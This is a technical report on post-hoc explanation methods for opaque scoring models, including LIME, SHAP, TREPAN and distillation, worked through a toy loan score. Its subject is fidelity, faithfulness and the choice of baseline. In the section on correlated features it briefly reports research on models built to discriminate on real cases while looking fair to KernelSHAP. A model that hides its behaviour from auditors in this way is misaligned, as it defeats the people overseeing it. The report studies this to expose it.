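# Post-hoc explanations that estimate feature weights: how to make them, test them and use them in law and diplomacy

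## What it means to explain a model from beside it

Lenders, hospitals and courts use statistical models to score people, and many of these models are too complex for a person to read. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. The procedure does not change the model. Typically it feeds inputs to the model, records the outputs, and estimates from them how much each input mattered to a given decision. The result is usually a short list of inputs with an estimated weight for each.

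The *main model* is the model being explained, which makes or informs the decision. Each of its inputs, such as an applicant's debt ratio, is a *feature*. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a main model may be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs of a secret model. Even the owner of an overly complicated model is in nearly the same position, because the full calculation is available but no one can understand it.

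### Scores that show their own weights

Some models need no second procedure. A lender might give every applicant 10 points of risk, then add 30 for a high debt ratio, 20 for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. An applicant with all three scores 70, and the missed payment costs 20 points in every file where it appears. This is a linear model, with the general form

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

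where each x is a feature and each k is its weight. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, read the direction of a feature's influence from the sign of its weight and the strength from its size (which works only if the features share a scale). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put the point in one line: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." A model simple enough for its own calculation to serve as the explanation is an *interpretable model*. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear score, as Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes.

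Even a linear model is impossible to take in if it has thousands of weights, and Lipton argues that a large linear model or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights are also easy to misread. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Either weight correctly describes what that model computes, but doesn't show what vaccines do.

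Even in a linear model, using a weight to explain one person's result requires a comparison. An *attribution* is a number assigned to a feature for its contribution to one output, and the *reference input*, or baseline, is the case or group of cases used for comparison. The missed payment above contributes 20 points when the applicant is compared with one who has never missed a payment. It contributes 20 × (1 − 0.25) = 15 points when the applicant is compared with the average of a group in which a quarter have missed one. Both numbers are correct, so an attribution is incomplete without its reference input.

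### Why trees and networks do not

A boosted-tree model also predicts by adding, but it adds scores from decision trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe one such system, which appeared in 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle published in 2015. Each tree sends a case through a series of yes/no tests of whether a feature reaches a threshold, until the case arrives at a leaf, which holds the score that the tree adds to the total. Chen and Guestrin ran experiments with 500 trees and a maximum depth of eight. A tree that deep can have 256 leaves, so the model can hold 128,000 scores. None of them is the weight of a feature, because each belongs to a combination of up to eight answers, and one feature may appear in hundreds of trees with a different threshold each time.

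A neural network often has a great many weights, which connect small computing units in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum before passing it on, so a feature's effect on the output depends on the values of all the other features.

### The loan example

A made-up score is enough to show the difficulty. It has three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: D, a high debt ratio; M, a missed payment; and S, a short credit history. The formula is

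score = 10 + 20D + 10S + 40DM

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant has all three features. She scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 = 80, and the lender refuses her. An applicant with none of them scores 10.

| | Longer credit history (S = 0) | Short credit history (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither D nor M | 10 | 20 |
| M only | 10 | 20 |
| D only | 30 | 40 |
| D and M | 70, refused | 80, refused |

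Because this formula is short enough to read, anyone can check an explanation against the right answer, which nobody has for a real boosted-tree model.

M has no single weight, because a missed payment adds 40 points when the debt ratio is high and nothing when it is not. This is an *interaction*, an effect that depends on two or more features together. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* explains that when features interact, the prediction cannot be expressed as a sum of separate feature effects. Looking inside the model would not help much. A neural network could compute the last term of the score with one unit that outputs D + M − 1 when this is above zero and zero otherwise, and then multiply that output by 40. M enters the unit with a weight of 1, which does not show whether M will add 40 points to an applicant's score or none.

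Several reasonable ways of measuring M's weight give different answers:

- Take each feature out of the applicant's file in turn, leaving the other two. The score falls by 40 without M, by 60 without D and by 10 without S. These add up to 110, though only 70 points separate her from the applicant with a clean file, because the joint 40 has gone in twice.
- Add each feature alone to the clean file. M adds 0, D adds 20 and S adds 10. That makes 30, and the joint 40 has vanished.
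- Average M's effect over all applicants. If half of them have high debt ratios, M is worth 20 points on average. If one in ten does, it is worth 4, and the model has not changed at all.

Three numbers that add up to the full 70 must include the joint 40. The formula does not determine how to allocate that 40 among them, so we have to choose a convention.

A *counterfactual* avoids the problem by stating only how the output would change if named features had been different. If the applicant had not missed a payment, she would have scored 40 and the lender would have approved the loan. If her credit history had been longer, she would have scored 70 and the lender would still have refused. Anyone with access to the model can check both claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) builds on a tradition in the philosophy of science in which a causal explanation consists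 of such claims, and adds that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation.

### One decision or the whole model

Many post-hoc methods fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the main model. A surrogate can be global, imitating the main model on all inputs, or local, imitating it only near one case. A global and a local surrogate can give the same feature different weights even when both are well made.

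Among applicants with high debt ratios, the loan score is exactly 30 + 40M + 10S. A local surrogate for the refused applicant could therefore match the score perfectly within that group, and would give M a weight of 40. In the group with low debt ratios, M's weight is zero. The best linear fit to all eight possible applicants, counted equally and using squared error, is 40D + 20M + 10S. It gives M a weight of 20, which is correct for no applicant. It misses all eight scores by 10 points, and it refuses the applicant with high debt and a short history, who scores 40 in the main model and 50 in the linear fit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that features important globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

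### Matching, being right and sounding right

That global surrogate matches the lender's decision for seven applicants out of eight. This share is its *output fidelity*, which is how closely its predictions match those of the main model. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which measures agreement with the facts. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both for decision trees that imitated neural networks on four data sets, and found fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9%. The tree for one data set, a set of DNA sequences, was a decent classifier, with 87.6% of test cases correct, but it had the lowest fidelity of the four, agreeing with its network on 85.7%.

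*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the main model used and how. An explanation can have high output fidelity without being faithful. Suppose every applicant in the lender's files with both a high debt ratio and a missed payment also has a store card, and nobody else does. The rule "refuse anyone with a store card" then matches every decision in the files, so its output fidelity is 100%, but it is unfaithful because the main model never received that feature.

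Rudin describes a case of this sort from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's outputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate built on race could match the scores well in either event, so the match cannot decide the matter. (Rudin's own conclusion is that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models.)

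*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A young applicant who is told that the lender refused her because of her short credit history will probably believe it, but here the explanation is false, since a longer history would have left her at 70. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case for a judge who takes it for the model's actual reasoning. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, have the same worry about software that classifies court judgments, where a convincing account can hide biased or arbitrary reasoning.

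Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

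Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses something by definition, so it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose and range of cases. That seems right, though it makes a yes-or-no verdict harder to give. Terminology also varies. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the case, which this report calls output fidelity.

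### Where the methods came from

Researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks in the early 1990s, and by 1995 there was enough work for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Some methods analysed the network unit by unit. Others treated it as a black box, an approach that *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) labels "pedagogical". Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN took the black-box approach. It sent the trained network real and invented cases, recorded the answers and grew a decision tree from them, and Craven and Shavlik remarked that it would work just as well on other opaque models. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, applies the same idea to one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model around it. Guestrin, one of the three authors of this leading explanation method, also co-wrote that year's paper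 on XGBoost, a leading opaque model. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory, and showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form.

### What to settle, and in what order

Anyone producing or judging such an explanation should start with what the person receiving it wants to know. The refused applicant's short credit history is part of the answer if she is asking why she scored 80 when others score 10, but not if she is asking why the lender refused her or what she could change to get the loan.

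It makes sense to choose a method only after deciding what question the explanation should answer. Local surrogates, divisions of the score among features and counterfactuals are used to answer different questions, so if an analyst chooses the software first, its method determines which question gets answered. Each method also needs its own reference input or range of nearby cases.

The next step, testing the explanation, requires rerunning the main model with the listed features changed to see whether the score moves as the explanation implies. The applicant herself seldom has the access to do this.

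Finally, what an explanation must provide depends on who will rely on it. An engineer looking for a fault can tolerate a surrogate that is wrong one time in ten, but a court deciding one person's case cannot tell whether the surrogate is wrong in that case. Lipton argues that someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation based on claims that could turn out false, and a way to change the decision if they do.

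## Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds its local surrogate from the main model's outputs alone. This makes it "model-agnostic", so an analyst can use it on both boosted trees and neural networks.

### How LIME computes its weights

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published has six steps:

1. Simplify the inputs. The analyst rewrites the case as a row of ones and zeros that a person can understand. For a text, each entry might stand for the presence of a word. For a photograph, each entry stands for a patch of similar pixels, which is either visible or greyed out. The case to be explained is all ones.
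2. Generate altered cases by switching some of the ones to zero at random.
3. Query the main model. Each altered case goes back into the format that the main model accepts, and the analyst records the output.
4. Weight the altered cases by closeness, so that those most like the original count most.
5. Fit a sparse linear model, meaning one with only a few nonzero weights, to the recorded outputs.
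6. Report those weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the main model, and g comes from a family of simple models, usually linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f around the explained case:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the altered cases. Each appears as z in the main model's format and as z′ in ones and zeros, and the squared bracket is the surrogate's squared error on that case. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from z to the original case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly with distance. Ω penalises complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g has at most K nonzero weights and to infinity otherwise, which caps the list at K items. Trying every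 list would take too long, so LIME picks K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

This procedure doesn't work for some models. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain its decision. If the main model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the main model on the altered cases and showing the user the result.

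### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

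Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but it had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

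That is a large change, but the sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students may have changed their answers partly because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. The fault was also easy to recognise once the snow was highlighted, and a fault in a list of weights for a loan decision would be harder to spot. The study also never showed the students a wrong explanation.

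LIME also exposed a fault that nobody had planted for the test. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but its explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The same classifier was right on 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. I find this case more persuasive than the husky example because the explanation led to a claim that a word count could confirm.

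### The loan example in four neighbourhoods

The loan score allows only eight possible cases, so we can run all of them instead of sampling. If all eight count equally, LIME's surrogate is the linear fit given earlier, 40D + 20M + 10S, where D is a high debt ratio, M a missed payment and S a short credit history. It predicts 70 for the refused applicant, who has all three and scores 80. Its R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.84. (The scores have a variance of 625, and errors of 10 points in every case leave 100 of it unexplained.)

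Now suppose each changed feature cuts a case's weight to a quarter. Cases that differ from hers in one, two and three features count for 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. This is LIME's closeness formula with σ of about 0.85, if d² is the number of changed features. The weights become 52, 32 and 10, and they move further as the neighbourhood shrinks:

| Each change multiplies a case's weight by | D | M | S | Prediction for her (true score 80) | Prediction for a clean file (true score 10) | Weighted R² |
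|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1/4 | 52 | 32 | 10 | 78.4 | −15.6 | 0.94 |
| 1/100 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 10 | 80.0 | −29.2 | 0.997 |
| nearly 0 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 80 | −30 | nearly 1 |

Every row is a correct least-squares fit to the same model. M's weight is 40 times the weighted share of cases that have a high debt ratio, because a missed payment affects the model's output only in those cases. That share is a half in the top row, four fifths in the next and nearly one in the bottom row.

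We cannot use R² to choose a row, because it rises as the neighbourhood shrinks. A straight line fits almost anything over a short enough distance. The bottom row has the best fit, and its weights correctly give the drop in score if she changed one feature and kept the other two. But they do not correctly divide her score among the features, because they count the joint 40 points twice. The top row would mislead her about whether she would get the loan without the missed payment. Its surrogate predicts a score of 50, which is still a refusal, but the main model would give her 40 and approve the loan. The quarter-weight surrogate predicts 46.4, which is correctly an approval.

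An earlier choice, and one that is easy to miss, is whether LIME explains the score or the yes/no decision. If it explains the decision, f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both D and M, so S gets a weight of zero in every neighbourhood. D and M get equal weights, 0.5 each in the widest neighbourhood and 0.8 each with quarter weights.

### Settings that change the answer

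There is no agreed width for the neighbourhood, and Garreau and von Luxburg's mathematical analysis of LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found no principled way to choose one. If the neighbourhood is too wide, LIME fits one simple model to everything. If it is too narrow and numerical features are sorted into bins, every case that counts towards the fit falls in the same bins as the original, so the surrogate is a constant and explains nothing. The default width in the public software grows with the number of features. For the loan example, it would put M only a little above 20, close to the top row of the table.

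How the software samples the altered cases matters as much. The table assumes that, before any weighting, half of the altered cases have each feature. For categories such as occupation, the software can instead draw values as often as they occur in the training data. If one customer in ten has a high debt ratio and one in four has missed a payment, sampling this way with quarter weights lowers D from 52 to about 43 and M from 32 to about 12, although neither the applicant nor the main model has changed. LIME also alters features independently, which produces cases that could not exist. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME generates people with two occupations or none if the analyst enters each occupation as a separate yes/no column.

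By default, LIME discretizes numerical features, which means it sorts their values into bins. It divides each feature into quartiles of the training data and replaces each value with a yes/no entry for whether it falls in the same quartile as the explained case. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the localModel package instead chooses bins for each explained case, and the iml package uses none, so two analysts can both report "LIME weights" for the same decision and mean different things.

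Binning changes what a weight means, because LIME then compares the average score inside the applicant's bin with the average outside it. In a made-up example, the score rises by one point for each percentage point of debt ratio, and four bins have average ratios of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The applicant is in the second bin. If all bins count equally, the outside average is 43 and her debt ratio gets a weight of about −13. If only the two neighbouring bins count, the outside average is 30 and the weight is zero, even though a higher debt ratio always raises the score.

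Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in an experiment. Their main model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that it ignored. At a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight a weight of about zero, but it gave x₁ a weight of 11.4 and x₂ only −4.1, though the two matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ disappeared. They conclude that LIME finds meaningful features, but that users should not trust the size of the weights much. They also show that the surrogate's prediction for the explained case generally has an error that extra sampling does not remove. The proofs cover only linear main models, but Garreau and von Luxburg expect LIME to behave worse with complicated ones. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reaches a more favourable result for linear models and simple decision trees, and leaves harder models to later work.

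Patel tested binning on a more realistic model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts from US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before the forest received it. The tests used two kinds of bins, with three, five or ten bins at a time. Patel then used LIME to explain the predictions for 120 people, switching off LIME's own binning so that it would not mix with the binning being tested.

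LIME's random sampling makes its weights differ from run to run, so Patel compared the effect of binning with the effect of running LIME again. Binning changed the weight on age by more than rerunning did in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. Without this comparison, the changes in all six would have looked like effects of binning. KernelSHAP, which the next section explains, varied less between runs, but its weights changed more with the bins. The three most important features stayed the same for the typical person throughout, so someone who read only the top of the list would have noticed no change. Anyone who quotes the weights should run LIME several times and report the spread.

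The fit was poor by the standard of the loan example. The median local R² was about 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. With LIME's default binning turned back on, the median rose to about 0.62. So for a typical person, the listed weights did not account for more than a third of the weighted variation in the forest's output near that person. These figures come from one model and one data set and may not hold for others.

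Limiting the number of features can remove a reason for the decision from the explanation. With all eight loan cases counted equally, keeping two features drops S and lowers R² from 0.84 to 0.80. Keeping one leaves only the debt ratio, with an R² of 0.64. That explanation omits the missed payment, even though the lender would have approved the loan if no payment had been missed.

An analyst can adjust the many open settings until the explanation "looks right", as Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) put it in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*. They tested LIME and four other methods on 2,000 artificial models with known feature contributions, and the errors grew as interactions became larger and more numerous. The analyst should therefore fix the width, sampling, binning and feature limit before seeing the result, and report them with the explanation.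 Repeating the fit at two or three widths takes little computation. If a weight doubles, as M's does in the table, the analyst should report the range and explain what makes the weight vary.

### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate needs no neighbourhood, but a decision tree used as one can run short of data as it grows, because each question splits the remaining cases into smaller groups. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing program, invents extra cases that fit all the earlier answers on a branch and has the network label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions to keep them readable.

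TREPAN's questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" In the loan example, the single question "are at least two of D and M true?" reproduces every refusal and approval, while the best linear surrogate gets one type of applicant wrong.

TREPAN has to be able to query the network, but outsiders often have only a file of past cases and their scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for that situation. It fits a transparent "mimic" model to the scores. The mimic adds up one curve per feature, plus terms for pairs of features where needed, so a reader can see each feature's effect on a graph. The method fits a second model of the same form to actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers defaulted. Where the two models differ, the scoring model may be using a feature in a way the outcomes don't justify.

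Researchers first tested the mimic model on scores whose features were known. A published score for weapon possession in New York police stops gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. For a Chicago police score, it gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not use.

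The mimics were much less accurate for COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score. No mimic, however flexible, got its typical error below about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 cases barely helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the real outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS (about 0.1), and showed little or no correlation for three other scores. This supports Rudin's objection to inferring COMPAS's use of race from a mimic. The mimic assigns higher risk to African Americans than the outcomes warrant, but race may be standing in for a key feature missing from the data.

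### Good averages, bad cases

A global surrogate hides local errors when the cases it gets wrong are too few to affect the average much. For example, the linear loan surrogate wrongly refuses applicants with a high debt ratio, a short history and no missed payment. If they make up 2% of the total and the surrogate makes no other errors, its output fidelity is 98%, even though it is wrong about all of them. TREPAN has a similar weakness because it chooses where to grow next by multiplying the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong. If the number of questions is limited, the tree may never add one that separates a rare type of case from the rest.

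These errors can affect mainly one group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately by sex or race in four data sets, on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for a disadvantaged group it was as much as 21% below the average. The audit included local surrogates, so fitting a new one for each person does not guarantee equal treatment.

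Unequal fidelity also distorts any check for discrimination that relies on the surrogate. Suppose a main model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, and its surrogate refuses 24% of women and 20% of men. The real gap is 10 points, but the surrogate's is 4. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this discrepancy always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, here 6 points for women and none for men. If the errors were equal in size and direction in both groups, the surrogate would show the correct gap, even if its overall fidelity were worse. Rebalancing the groups while fitting the surrogate narrowed the differences in fidelity in some settings but did not eliminate them, so an auditor needs to know the fidelity for each group as well as the average.

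## Dividing a decision among its inputs with Shapley values

LIME's weights do not have to add up to the difference they explain. In the narrowest neighbourhood, the refused applicant's weights for her high debt ratio (D), missed payment (M) and short credit history (S) added up to 110, although only 70 points separate her from an applicant with a clean file. The best-known rule for dividing exactly 70 points among the three, including the 40 that D and M produce together, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

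### Averaging over every order

Start from the clean file, which scores 10, and give it the applicant's features one at a time until it matches hers. Each feature gets credit for the rise in the score when it arrives. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | D | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, S | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| D, S, M | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| S, D, M | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| M, D, S | 60 | 0 | 10 |
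| M, S, D | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| S, M, D | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **40** | **20** | **10** |

The joint 40 is credited to whichever of D and M is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 20 of it on average, and D gets another 20 of its own. Every row adds up to 70, so the averages do too.

Listing orders is wasteful, because a feature's contribution depends only on which features are already there and not on how they got there. The usual formula therefore sums over sets. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

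φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of features in T. Game theorists call v the *characteristic function*. It gives the payoff for each set, which here is the score of a file that takes the features in T from the applicant and the rest from the clean file. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when T is empty or holds two features, and 1/6 when T holds one. Adding M raises the score by 40 when T is {D} or {D, S}, and by nothing when T is empty or {S}, so M's Shapley value is 40/6 + 40/3 = 20.

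Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only method that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
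- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

The loan score shows why they allow only one division. Additivity lets us split the score into 20D, 10S and 40DM and divide each part separately. Only D affects the first part and only S affects the second, so D gets 20 and S gets 10. D and M have the same effect on the third, so by symmetry each gets 20.

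Additivity is the least obvious of the four conditions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy axiom. They point out that the other conditions are also satisfied by a much cruder rule, which gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the gap equally among the rest. In the loan example, that rule would give the short credit history 23.3 points, though it never adds more than 10. Additivity is therefore worth having for a score like this one, but the equal split of the joint 40 is still a convention.

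### From games to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee applied this result to explanations in SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties together. First, the base value and the numbers must add up to the main model's output. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, the method must be consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or the third property.

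Most models cannot score a file with missing values, so the analyst has to decide what v(T) means before using the formula. In SHAP, v(T) is the model's average output given that the features in T have the applicant's values. This is the average output over everyone in the reference data when T is empty, and the applicant's own output when T contains every feature.

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, and 30 features have more than a billion, so the software needs shortcuts. KernelSHAP, which works on any main model, uses LIME's regression with a different weight for each altered case. If a case takes k of its n features from the applicant and the rest from the reference data, its weight is

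π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the fit to match the main model exactly at the reference and at the applicant. With ten features, a case that takes one feature from the applicant weighs 0.1, and a case that takes five weighs about 0.0014. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP counts cases that are nearly all reference as heavily as cases that are nearly all applicant.

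The loan example is small enough to do by hand. All six intermediate cases get the same weight, 1/3. If we require the three numbers to total 70, the squared error becomes

(D − 20)² + (D − 60)² + M² + (M − 40)² + 2(S − 10)²

This is smallest at the Shapley values, where D is 40 (halfway between 20 and 60), M is 20 (halfway between 0 and 40) and S is 10. With more features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the sets, so its estimates vary between runs. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments on two decision trees, it needed fewer queries than sampling the sets directly to reach similar accuracy.

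Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, three men earn $5 because the best of them answered five quiz questions correctly, while the second answered four and the third none. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that the division seems fair to people who already know how the payout is determined. The study provides little evidence about whether users of a real model, who don't know how it works, would read the numbers correctly.

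TreeSHAP is a faster method for boosted trees and other models made of decision trees. Kumar and colleagues describe it as estimating the averages from the share of training cases that reached each leaf. Suppose a tree tests D first and, if the debt ratio is high, tests M next, with scores of 30 and 70 at the two leaves. To find v({D}), TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch at the first test. M is not in the set, so it takes both branches at the second. If a quarter of the high-debt training cases had missed a payment, the result is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40. Because of additivity, the values for 500 trees are the sums of the values for each tree. TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so it gives the same answer every time.

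### What the applicant is compared with

All of the loan values so far compare the applicant with a clean file. Other reference inputs give other values:

| Reference input | Its score | Gap to explain | D | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 10 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payment only | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| High debt ratio only | 30 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Average of all eight possible applicants | 35 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

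The first two references have the same score, so the gap is 70 in both rows, but M falls from 20 to zero. A feature that the applicant shares with the reference always gets zero in a one-to-one comparison, however much the model relies on it. The third row does the same to D, although the lender would have approved the loan if her debt ratio had been lower. A lender who wanted to keep the debt ratio out of the explanation could do so without any false arithmetic, just by comparing her with someone who also has a high one. The choice of reference therefore needs a justification before anyone calculates the values. (United States credit rules address some acceptable comparison groups, which matter when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal.)

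The last row is the average of eight comparisons, one with each possible applicant. This is closest to what SHAP software usually does with a set of reference cases. It explains why the score was 80 and not 35, even though no applicant can score 35. Kumar and colleagues raise this as a general problem, because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and the average output may never occur. They credit Merrick and Taly with a clearer reading, in which each comparison explains why the model gave this output rather than the output for a particular reference case. A single reference, or a small group with a description, makes it easier to tell whether the comparison is the one the applicant had in mind.

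As with LIME, the values also change if the analyst explains the refusal instead of the score. With the clean file as the baseline, D and M then get 0.5 each and S gets zero.

### When features are correlated

In a simpler model, the score is 20D. The lender's files also contain P, an exact copy of D, which the model ignores. Half the applicants have both D and P, and the other half have neither. An applicant with both scores 20 and the average score is 10, so there are 10 points to divide.

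The Shapley values depend on how we calculate the average score when we know only that P is 1. Under one convention, we hold P at 1 and draw D from the whole population, as if the two were unrelated. The average remains 10, so P adds nothing, and the values are 10 for D and 0 for P. Under the other, we average over actual applicants with P = 1. They all have D = 1 too, so the average is 20. P is now as informative as D, and each gets 5.

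Researchers call the first convention *interventional*, because it amounts to changing some features and leaving the others alone, and the second *conditional*. They also describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". Suppose a second lender uses the model 20P, which gives every real applicant the same score as the first model. The conditional convention assigns 5 to both D and P in each model, while the interventional convention assigns 0 to D and 10 to P in the second model. The debate is mainly about whether the two models should have different explanations.

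Kumar and colleagues set out both sides of the debate over whether to give weight to a feature that cannot change the output. Merrick and Taly find doing so paradoxical, but Adler and colleagues want an audit to detect indirect influence, as when a lender discriminates by race through postcodes. An auditor who looks only at which columns the model reads would miss that discrimination.

Each convention has drawbacks. The interventional one, like LIME, queries the main model on cases that could not exist, such as an applicant with D = 1 and P = 0. If a file contains debt, income and the ratio of the two, the software will query the model on ratios that do not match the debts and incomes. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs may be meaningless, but they still enter the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real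 cases but not on the artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP's explanations make the models look fair.

The conditional convention requires an estimate of how the features vary together, for every set of features. It also makes the values depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the score is 40DM, with D and M independent and each present in half of all applicants. An applicant with both scores 30 points above the average, and D and M get 15 each. If the analyst adds P, the unused copy of D, M rises to 16.7, while D and P get 6.7 each, or 13.3 together. With nine identical debt columns, M would get 19 and the nine would share 11. The model's calculation is the same in every case. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and note that it could make two fairness audits of effectively the same model disagree.

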